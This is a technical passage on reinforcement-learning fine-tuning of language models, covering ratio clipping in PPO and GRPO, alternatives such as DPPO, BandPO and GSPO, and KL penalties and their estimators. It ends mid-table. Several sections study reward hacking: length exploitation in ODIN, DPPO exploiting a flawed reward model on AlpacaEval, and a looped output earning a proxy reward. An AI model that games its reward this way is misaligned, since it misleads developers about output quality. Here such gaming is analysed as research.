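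The paper's own method, TOPR, treats good and bad responses differently. A response with a positive reward gets the ordinary log-probability update, while the update for a response with a negative reward is multiplied by its importance ratio, capped at 1. If the probability of a bad response has fallen from 0.2 when it was sampled to 0.01, its update is multiplied by 0.05. The update therefore shrinks gradually as the response becomes less likely, with no fixed cutoff. On GSM8K, the policy trained with TOPR kept improving after it had moved far from the policy that generated the samples.

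Clipping can also fail to prevent a collapse. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on samples of different ages. Training remained stable with fresh samples. With older samples, the policy's entropy fell faster, and training became less stable and sometimes collapsed suddenly, even though clipping affected more tokens. This may be partly because models write longer responses to hard problems, which they more often get wrong, so tokens with negative advantages outnumber the others and dominate the update.

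Clipping by ratio can also misjudge the size of a change for very rare or very common tokens, which may contribute to the instability.

### Small changes add up

The policy can change a great deal even when every importance ratio stays within its interval, because the interval applies to each token separately. If the probability of each token in a 100-token response rises from 0.5 to 0.6, each ratio is 1.2 and PPO clips none of them, but the whole response becomes about 83 million times more probable in one round.

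The limit also restarts with every batch, so changes compound from round to round. For the earlier example of a one-token answer that starts at 0.01 and gains 20% each time, the figures are:

| Rounds completed | Probability of the answer | Importance ratio at the end of the round | Probability relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
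| 20 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 38 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 95 |

After 25 rounds, the answer is almost certain. Limiting the total change requires a comparison with a fixed reference policy.

The importance ratio also does not measure whether a text resembles ordinary language. Once a policy has started to write loops, its next batch will contain loops, and every token in them starts the round with a ratio of 1, just as the tokens of a well-written answer do. Clipping therefore could not prevent the failure of the policy that Rita and colleagues rewarded for likelihood.

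### Evidence that clipping reduced reward hacking

Clipping may still make reward hacking less severe in a run of limited length. *ODIN* (2024) studied a common hack in which a model writes longer answers because the reward model overrates length. The researchers expected clipping to help because it stops training from raising the probability of a well-rewarded response once its ratio has passed $1+\epsilon$.

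They trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with PPO and set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the original Vicuna's on 300 prompts. Because GPT-4 can favour longer answers, the researchers compared the best score each setting achieved at a given average length. A score of 50 meant equal numbers of wins and losses, and each additional point meant that wins exceeded losses by another 1% of the prompts.

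Smaller values of $\epsilon$ raised the best scores by around 2.5 points, or seven or eight more net wins in 300 comparisons. When the researchers also capped the reward, this pattern disappeared, and $\epsilon$ values of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2.

*ODIN* also varied how many samples the policy generated before each set of updates. With 32, the policy made one update and then generated new samples, so every importance ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. With 256, seven of every eight samples were out of date by the time the policy trained on them. Training on older samples tended to produce longer answers, and at lengths close to the original model's, scores were lower than with fresh samples. The researchers had expected older samples to reduce hacking, since an earlier policy would have learned less of the hack. Some of the benefit of a small $\epsilon$ may have come from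 limiting the harm that these older samples caused.

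## When does ratio clipping misjudge a change?

PPO limits the importance ratio, a token's new probability divided by its old one, and stops pushing the probability once it has changed by about a fifth. Because this limit is relative, clipping can block harmless, tiny changes to unlikely tokens while allowing larger changes to likely tokens that alter what the model usually writes. Clipping is also less reliable for long responses, and when the software computes slightly different probabilities during sampling and training.

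### How much probability moves

Qi and colleagues compare a rare token with a common one:

| Token | Probability when sampled | Probability now | Importance ratio | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

PPO stops raising the rare token's probability if its advantage is positive, because its ratio of 100 is above the limit of 1.2. PPO keeps lowering the common token's probability if that token's advantage is negative, because its ratio of 0.81 is still inside the interval, even though its probability has changed 19 times as much in absolute terms.

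The total variation distance measures how much probability has moved across the whole vocabulary. It is half the sum of the absolute changes:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\pi_\theta(a) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big| = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\, \big|r(a) - 1\big|$$

Here $a$ runs over the possible next tokens and $r(a)$ is the importance ratio of each. In the second form, the total variation distance is half the average distance between $r(a)$ and 1 over tokens sampled from the old policy. Clipping in PPO depends on the ratio of only one sampled token.

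Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens and that an update changes their probabilities as follows.

| Token | Before | After | Distance of the ratio from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99 |

The change in the distribution is small, with a total variation distance of 0.0099, whichever token is sampled. But a check on one sampled token gives 0.01 if the token is A, which happens 99% of the time, and 99 if it is C, which happens once in 10,000 samples.

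### Rare tokens and the loss of variety

A policy can learn a new approach only by making some unlikely tokens more likely. Under the usual clipping limits, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before PPO stops raising it, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for reasoning models, links this imbalance to entropy collapse. In the paper's early experiments, the policy's entropy fell quickly and its responses to some prompts became nearly identical.

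*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, describes a feedback loop in which the policy explores less as entropy falls, so training reinforces the common patterns even more. The reward may not be the cause. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Park and colleagues in which clipping with equal limits on both sides reduced entropy even when the rewards were random. The loss of entropy slows learning and makes output less varied, which is a form of sharpening, but it doesn't necessarily lead to looping or blank answers.

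*DAPO* proposes a remedy, Clip-Higher, which raises only the upper limit, typically to 1.28. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that this helped preserve entropy in long training runs. But very rare tokens gain little extra freedom. If a token's probability could rise only to the limit in each round, going from 0.0001 to 0.01 would take 26 rounds with a limit of 1.2 and 19 with a limit of 1.28. The policy would also have to sample the token often enough for training to reinforce it.

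No fixed interval suits both unlikely and likely tokens, because raising the upper limit much further to give unlikely tokens more room leaves likely ones with no effective limit. Li and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.08, which could rise by 0.4 only if the upper limit were at least 6. That limit would never affect a token at 0.8, whose ratio cannot exceed 1.25.

### Limiting the change in probability

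Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which replaces the limit on the ratio with a limit on the divergence between the old and new policies, measured as either total variation or KL. Like PPO, DPPO blocks only updates that would push a token's probability further from its old value. In its simplest form, DPPO uses only the sampled token to estimate the total variation distance, as $|\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}}|$.

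Li and colleagues start from the same idea but convert the limit into a clipping interval for each token. If $p$ is the token's old probability and $\delta$ is the limit on total variation, the interval is

$$1 - \frac{\delta}{p} \;\le\; r \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\delta}{p}$$

Keeping the ratio within $\delta/p$ of 1 keeps a token's new probability within $\delta$ of its old probability $p$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.11, and a probability of 0.8 can fall to 0.7. For total variation, this is the same rule as the simple form of DPPO.

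An estimate based only on the sampled token can miss changes in the probabilities of other tokens. If the sampled token's probability stays at 0.2 while 0.3 of the probability moves between two other tokens, the estimated change is zero. Qi and colleagues also tried tracking the 20 most probable tokens, but this brought no significant improvement.

Neither method guarantees that an update will improve the policy, so the evidence for their limits comes from experiments. Qi and colleagues mostly used a total variation limit of 0.2, about a thousand times the 0.0002 that their theory required in the earlier example of a 1,000-token response.

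### Is it the looser limits or the tighter ones that help?

Qi and colleagues removed clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, and the model learned considerably faster. This is good evidence that clipping rare tokens slows learning. They also list the tokens that clipping blocked most often in another model, and take the presence of numbers and words such as "Wait" and "Since" as a sign that clipping interferes with reasoning. But the lists rank tokens by raw count, so common tokens would appear in them anyway, as "the" does.

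In five larger experiments, on Qwen3 models with 8 or 30 billion parameters, DPPO earned higher rewards than GRPO with Clip-Higher and remained stable. With Clip-Higher, entropy was excessively high in all five experiments and training collapsed in one.

Much of DPPO's advantage probably comes from its looser treatment of rare tokens. Like PPO, DPPO with a total variation limit of 0.2 would not stop a token's probability from falling from 0.99 to 0.80. PPO's lower limit stops a token after it has lost a fifth of its probability, which is never more than 0.2, so PPO is at least as strict about decreases for every token. The KL version of DPPO is stricter with common tokens, and its usual limit of 0.05 would stop the same token at about 0.92.

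Li and colleagues provide evidence that stricter limits on common tokens also help. They trained four models with a KL limit, then loosened the upper limits for common tokens to match Clip-Higher and repeated the training. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Model | Standard clipping | Clip-Higher | BandPO | BandPO, loosened for common tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
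| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.37% | 39.46% | 40.40% | 39.31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.57% | 20.47% | 22.00% | 20.54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.04% | 48.37% | 51.44% | 50.57% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.08% | 46.57% | 47.41% | 47.17% |

Loosening the limits lowered accuracy for all four models, though only slightly for the largest. BandPO's lead over Clip-Higher also depends on the KL limit. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 22.00% with a limit of 0.05, but 20.38% with 0.03 and 20.33% with 0.10, both slightly below Clip-Higher.

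For that model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens overall as standard clipping, but it clipped almost no rare tokens whose probability was increasing. Entropy settled at about 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with standard clipping. Clip-Higher kept entropy similarly stable, so variety in the model's outputs can't alone explain why BandPO did better than Clip-Higher.

### Other ways to treat a clipped token

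CISPO, introduced with the MiniMax-M1 model, keeps an update for every token and caps only the importance ratio that multiplies it. The argument for it is that PPO discards the gradient from clipped tokens, which are often the rare ones that begin a new line of reasoning. Qi and colleagues object that capping the ratio doesn't stop the policy from moving further away. Training with CISPO collapsed completely in one of their five larger experiments and was unstable in others. However, they were comparing it with their own method, and CISPO may do better with other settings.

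*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over the next token. If the divergence exceeds the limit, the method replaces the new distribution with the closest one within it. Training computes the ratio from this replacement, so a token at the limit can still influence the update. An extra term pulls the model itself towards the replacement.

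With GRPO, Qwen3-8B scored 69.1% on new problems from the training collection using this method, compared with 64.0% using ordinary clipping. On a wider set of mathematics tests, accuracy rose only from 54.1% to 55.1%. The method adjusted roughly as many tokens as clipping blocked, so the improvement did not come simply from being stricter. Becker and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

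*TROLL* and DPPO differ on how much of the distribution a method needs to examine. With *TROLL*, Becker and colleagues got poor updates when they kept at most 16 tokens at each position and good ones with 64. With DPPO, Qi and colleagues did well with one. Both findings may hold, because *TROLL* has to construct a new distribution, whereas DPPO only uses the distribution to determine whether to block an update.

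BAPO, from Xi and colleagues, still clips by ratio but adjusts the limits at every update. The upper limit starts at 1.2 and can rise to 3, and the lower limit starts at 0.6 and can rise to 0.9. The algorithm raises them until tokens with positive advantages contribute at least 40% of the training signal, because Xi and colleagues attribute instability to an excess of tokens with negative advantages. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7% over two years of the exam with BAPO and 64.2% with GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 83.5% with BAPO and 81.7% with GRPO. When Becker and colleagues tested BAPO, it did slightly better than ordinary clipping but clearly worse than *TROLL*.

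The next table applies several of these rules to the two tokens from the start of the section, assuming the rare token has a positive advantage and the common token a negative one.

| Rule | Rare token, now at 0.01 | Common token, now at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 0.8 to 1.2 | no push | pushes down |
| Clip-Higher, 0.8 to 1.28 | no push | pushes down |
| BAPO | no push | pushes down unless the lower limit has risen above 0.81 |
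| CISPO | pushes up | pushes down |
| DPPO, total variation limit 0.2 | pushes up | pushes down |
| DPPO, total variation limit 0.15 | pushes up | no push |
| BandPO, KL limit 0.05 | pushes up | no push |

### Should the lower limit be looser too?

The researchers disagree most about rare tokens with negative advantages. *DAPO* leaves the lower limit unchanged, on the grounds that loosening it would drive these tokens' probabilities to zero and narrow the range of responses. Xi and colleagues loosened it and found that performance fell and entropy collapsed faster.

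Qi and colleagues loosened the clipping limits only for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Loosening the upper limit alone kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Loosening the lower limit alone made early learning much faster, but performance later dropped as entropy collapsed. Loosening both made training fast and stable.

In both studies, loosening only the lower limit eventually caused entropy to collapse. The studies used different models, and Xi and colleagues did not restrict the change to rare tokens, so the results don't settle whether loosening the lower limit is worthwhile when the upper limit is loosened too.

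### Better limits and reward hacking

A more accurate limit on each update can also help a policy to exploit a flawed reward more quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct against a reward model, then tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a rival. After 150 steps, the results were:

| Training | Reward | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
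|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 69.38% | 59.39% |
| GRPO | 36.70 | 72.20% | 77.05% |
| DPPO | 51.32 | 79.93% | 80.90% |

By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.27 and GRPO's to 45.24, but later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, so they report results from step 150. DPPO made better use of the reward model at first but did not prevent the policy from exploiting it.

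### Long responses

Token ratios are noisy, and over a long response the noise can build up and make training unstable. *ACLArena* (2026) gives this as its reason for training agents with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) instead of GRPO.

GSPO, which *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced, uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log r_t\right)$$

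This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the earlier example of 200 tokens that each become 5% more probable, $s$ is 1.05 instead of about 17,000. Without this length adjustment, a few tokens could dominate the ratio, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping intervals.

Averaging also makes the ratio much less variable. If the log-ratios of 1,000 tokens vary independently by about 0.1, their mean varies by only about 0.003. Clipping the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 would then almost never have an effect, so GSPO needs a far narrower interval.

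GSPO can't clip tokens individually. Suppose the probability of one token in a 1,000-token response falls from 0.99 to 0.001 and the others don't change. The ratio for the response is 0.993. If that is outside the clipping interval and the advantage is negative, GSPO discards the update for all 1,000 tokens. If it is inside, GSPO keeps lowering the probability of the token that changed. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that the narrow intervals GSPO often needs can slow learning. Other methods use units larger than a token but smaller than a response, such as segments in *HISPO* (2026) and parts of sentences in *SSPO* (2025).

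With the length adjustment, $s$ also no longer corrects exactly for outdated samples. If both tokens in a two-token response rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the response becomes 1.44 times as probable, but $s$ is only 1.2. This may matter little in practice. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reports a preliminary test on a 30-billion-parameter model in which the learning curve stayed almost the same when the ratio was used only for clipping, not as a weight. GSPO's benefit therefore seems to come mainly from discarding responses whose probability has changed too much.

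GSPO does not always make training stable. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, GSPO with clipping diverged, and Qwen3-8B ended with 0% accuracy on its training problems. With *TROLL*'s projection instead of clipping, the model reached 73.6%. The clipping interval may have contributed to the failure, because GSPO requires a narrow one.

### When sampling and training software disagree

Sampling and training software can compute different probabilities from identical parameters, for example because of rounding errors or small differences in how the programs carry out the calculation. As a result, importance ratios may not start at exactly 1.

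Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the sampling and training programs computed for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The ratios varied widely for rare tokens, while the total variation distance was much more stable. Suppose the two programs' probabilities for a token differ by 0.0003. If the token has a probability of 0.001 in the sampling program and 0.0013 in the training program, the ratio is 1.3, so clipping can block the token's update before any training. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the same difference gives a ratio of only 1.0003.

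The mismatch can also grow during training until the rewards collapse. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should eventually train it to solve nearly all of them. They used a low-precision number format to make instability easier to see. DPPO achieved nearly perfect rewards. When they used importance ratios without limiting the update, the mismatch grew and the rewards collapsed, even at a very low learning rate.

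At most 0.5% of updates seemed to cause the instability. Training became stable when the researchers blocked only the updates that had lowered the probability of a token in a badly rewarded response by 0.5 or more. PPO's ordinary lower limit would also block these updates, because a token that loses 0.5 of probability has a ratio of 0.5 or less. The test therefore supports having a limit, but it doesn't show that a limit on the ratio is inadequate.

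The denominator also mattered. Many training programs recompute the old probabilities with the training software, which makes the ratios start at 1 but hides the mismatch with the probabilities recorded during sampling. Training collapsed when the limit used the recomputed probabilities, even with DPPO. Training stayed stable with the recorded probabilities, and the researchers estimate that using them cuts the computation needed for training by about 25%.

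Other remedies address the mismatch more directly:

- Developers can use more precise arithmetic or make the two programs carry out their calculations identically, although this can slow training or tie them to particular software.
- In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, the training program can reuse the choices that the sampling program made. DPPO without this technique did better than the competing methods with it, and adding it improved DPPO further.
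- Capping large importance ratios reduces the noise in the updates. In Qi and colleagues' small-model test, however, it made training collapse sooner, possibly because it mostly weakens the updates for rare tokens.

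## Why measure drift by a ratio to a reference policy?

Clipping the importance ratio doesn't limit total drift, so developers can also penalise the reference ratio. This penalty changes which policy is best. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfectly accurate.

### Where reward alone leads

Suppose a policy can give three replies to a prompt, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If it gives each a third of the time, its average reward is 0.67. Moving probability from a worse reply to a better one always raises the average, so the best policy gives the first reply every time and averages 0.9. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. When several replies tie for the highest reward, the best policies give only those, in any proportions.

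Korbak and colleagues argue that neither better exploration nor a better reward would solve the problem. A policy that had tried every possible output would still settle on the one with the highest reward. Even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly, they say, we wouldn't want a language model that could write only one thing. They cite earlier studies of translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code in which training for reward made text less fluent, less varied or more repetitive.

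Training usually stops well before the policy reaches this optimum, but every update pushes towards it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the objective itself, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. The best policy then produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward, so the three replies would get 45%, 40% and 15%. This prevents collapse without any penalty, but the worst reply keeps a sizeable share.

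### The two parts of the penalty

The usual remedy is to subtract a KL penalty from the average reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting from it. The divergence is the average log of the reference ratio. Because the log of a ratio is a difference of two logs, the penalty splits into two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out in a lemma:

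$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)] + H(\pi)$$

The first part rewards the policy for writing text that has high probability under the reference policy. Used alone, it is a likelihood reward like the one that led Rita and colleagues' policy to loop, and the policy that maximises it always writes the reference's most probable text. The second part, $H(\pi)$, is the policy's entropy, which rewards variety. A policy that maximised only entropy would spread probability evenly over every possible string of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish.

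Suppose the reference policy gives a looped output a probability of 0.02 and each of 980 ordinary outputs a probability of 0.001. The table shows how the two parts balance for three policies.

| Policy | Average log-probability under the reference | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| always writes the loop | −3.91 | 0 | −3.91 |
| same as the reference | −6.85 | 6.85 | 0 |
| never writes the loop, and writes the others equally often | −6.91 | 6.89 | −0.02 |

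The loop is 20 times as probable as any other output, so a policy trained to maximise likelihood alone would write it every time. If the objective also includes entropy, the best policy is the reference itself, which writes the loop 2% of the time.

### The best policy under the penalty

Adding a reward shifts the optimum away from the reference policy. To find it, we maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

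subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a standard way to handle such a constraint. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one output and setting the result to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1 \right) + \lambda = 0$$

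The log of the reference ratio is therefore $R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

In other words, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, then rescales so that the total is 1. Substituting this back into the objective confirms that it is a maximum:

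$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. In *Lecture 10*, from a course based on his textbook, Lambert derives the same relation and describes $\pi^*$ as the reference policy tilted by the reward.

Outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. Suppose again that a problem has two correct solutions, which the reference policy writes 60% and 10% of the time. If only correct solutions earn a reward and $\beta$ is small, the best policy writes them about 86% and 14% of the time. Their odds are still six to one, although any split between them would earn the same reward. The penalty can therefore preserve variety, but only variety that the reference policy already has.

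This limits how much variety the penalty can guarantee. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find that the best policy tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards, both of which are common in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* notes that every output with some probability under the reference policy keeps some under $\pi^*$, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. However, the probability an output keeps can be tiny.

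### A loop that earns an extra point

Suppose that the proxy reward wrongly gives the looped output 1 point and every ordinary output 0. The loop's share under the best policy is

$$\frac{0.02\, e^{1/\beta}}{0.02\, e^{1/\beta} + 0.98}$$

| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Share of looped outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.8% |

A policy that always loops has a divergence of $\log(1/0.02)$, or 3.91. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 3.91 points, far more than the 1 point gained by looping. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is only 0.39 points, so looping gives a net gain.

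The penalty protects more against rarer outputs, but it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. The loop reaches a probability of one half when $\beta$ falls to about 0.26. An output with a reference probability of one in a million, 20,000 times rarer than the loop, reaches one half at about 0.07. Training can produce a loop fairly easily because repetition is already probable under the reference policy.

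Only the ratio of the reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.05 may constrain the policy tightly in one training run and loosely in another if their rewards have different scales.

### Is the penalty a form of Bayesian updating?

The formula for $\pi^*$ resembles Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues regard this as the real justification for the penalty. In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. If $\beta = 1$, then $e^R$ is that probability, and the best policy is the reference policy conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

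Suppose the reference policy answers a question with a joke 60% of the time and plainly 40% of the time. The joke has a 50% chance of being inoffensive, and the plain answer is certain to be inoffensive. Given that the answer must be inoffensive, Bayes' rule lowers the joke's share to 0.3/0.7, or 43%. With the coefficient $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy raises each answer's chance of being inoffensive to the tenth power, as if there were ten independent pieces of the same evidence, and the joke's share falls to 0.15%. Korbak and colleagues point out that the coefficient can be treated as part of the reward. The result is then still a Bayesian update, but on much stronger evidence than the original reward supplied.

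This view separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. For example, if the only requirement is that the text contain no swear words, developers can sample from the reference policy and discard any output that fails. The remaining outputs follow the target distribution exactly, so no training is needed.

Korbak and colleagues question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term leads to collapse, while a method called Generative Distributional Control works well by minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence explains why the usual method of maximising reward with a divergence term works. But Generative Distributional Control also needs a description of what people want, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward is unimportant.

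The main disagreement is about whether variety is valuable in itself. Someone who asks for 17 × 24 wants the answer 408 every time. Someone who wants ten different story ideas does need variety, but a developer could reward differences among the ten directly, which seems closer to the goal than staying near an old model. On the view that variety is not valuable in itself, the penalty is a practical aid that keeps the policy exploring and keeps its text similar to the text on which the reward model is accurate.

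Defenders of the Bayesian view can reply that no reward model is perfect, and that a model trained on much human writing contains information about good text that the reward leaves out. Korbak and colleagues accept that people may want only the single best translation or summary, but answer that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often poor.

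The case for preserving variety depends on the quality of the reference policy and the reward. It is weak when the reward is perfect and the question has one right answer, but much stronger when the reward model is flawed and the request is open-ended.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also gives little guidance on choosing $\beta$ and does not explain why the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues (2022) found.

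### Does the penalty preserve language?

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) were the first to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to Lambert. They chose a target for the KL divergence and let the training program adjust the coefficient after each update:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t (1 + 0.1\, e_t), \qquad e_t = \operatorname{clip}\left( \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2 \right)$$

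If the policy drifts too far, the penalty coefficient rises and pulls it back. When drift is 50% over the target, the error is clipped to 0.2, so the coefficient rises by 2%. Runs with different random seeds ended with similar amounts of drift, which made them easier to compare. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of penalty to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Most later recipes have used a small fixed coefficient.

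Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, explain that the penalty helps keep the policy from writing unnatural text that the reward model scores highly. They trained Google's smallest PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on another language model's preferences. Human judges preferred its summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time. Lee and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.05 throughout, so these results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

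Comparing runs with and without a penalty gives better evidence. In Rita and colleagues' experiment with movie reviews, a tuned penalty made the reviews pass for human writing far more often. But a penalty can prevent useful changes, as it did when Yoon and colleagues strengthened theirs.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a theoretical analysis of models that learn to find paths. Without a KL penalty, the models' outputs kept getting less varied. Adding the penalty preserved some of the original variety but made the models less accurate on the training problems. The analysis suggests that the penalty helps when the original model is already capable and holds back learning when that model is weak.

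*PrAg-PO* (2026) tested a strong penalty (coefficient 0.04) in long GRPO runs on mathematics. The penalty delayed the collapse of training, but accuracy was much lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the wording of the prompts. All these experiments suggest that the penalty restrains harmful drift, but none identifies a coefficient that separates harmful changes from useful ones in general.

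### When an estimate pushes the wrong way

A program can't compute the divergence over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the policy's own samples. The two most common estimates are known as K1 and K3:

$$\text{K1} = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \text{K3} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1 - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

In the earlier example, the reference policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the current policy answers "yes" 90% of the time.

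| Sampled answer | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| no | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| average under the current policy | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Both averages equal the true divergence. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, although here both vary by about the same amount.

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy affects the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. Some training programs add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it, which captures only the first effect. Others subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, which captures only the second.

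For K1, the first effect averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, while adding it to the loss gives no restraint. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) proves the result for the loss and also shows that K3 in the loss produces the gradient of the divergence with the two policies swapped.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried all four combinations, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. The table shows their results beside the gradients for the "yes" or "no" example. When the gradient is positive, training lowers the probability of "yes", which moves the policy back towards the reference policy.

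| Use of the estimate | Average gradient in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| exact divergence | 2.20 | – |
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | stable |

With K3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. The penalty is 2.39 for "no" and only 0.14 for "yes", so the policy learns to output "no" even less often. K1 in the loss adds only noise, which Shah and colleagues suggest causes the instability.

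K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO uses, restrains the policy but leads to a different optimum. Tang and Munos give the best policy as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is again a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we treat each output in the loop example as a single choice, the loop's share becomes 14% at $\beta = 1$, 76% at 0.25 and 90% at 0.1, compared with 5%, 53% and 99.8% for the intended penalty. This version is therefore more lenient towards the loop when the coefficient is high and stricter when it is low. With longer responses, a separate loss for each token introduces a further error, because it ignores how an early token affects drift later in the text.

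Shah and colleagues got better results from putting K1 in the reward than from putting K3 in the loss. With a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's scores were about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, which were not part of its training. Llama's scores were about 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on science.

### Why recent recipes drop the penalty

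In Shah and colleagues' main experiments, lower coefficients gave higher accuracy for both stable versions. Many developers of reasoning models have removed the penalty altogether. *DAPO* does so on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point when it learns to write long chains of thought, so limiting that movement is unnecessary. This explains why a strong penalty might interfere with learning, but it doesn't show that all the movement is useful. The paper's breakdown of how much each technique added to accuracy has no entry for removing the penalty.

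Lambert describes the same choice in three 2026 recipes for models that use tools. Two are for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, large open models from Chinese developers. The third, TMax, which Lambert helped develop, trains agents that work in a computer terminal.

| Recipe | KL penalty | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
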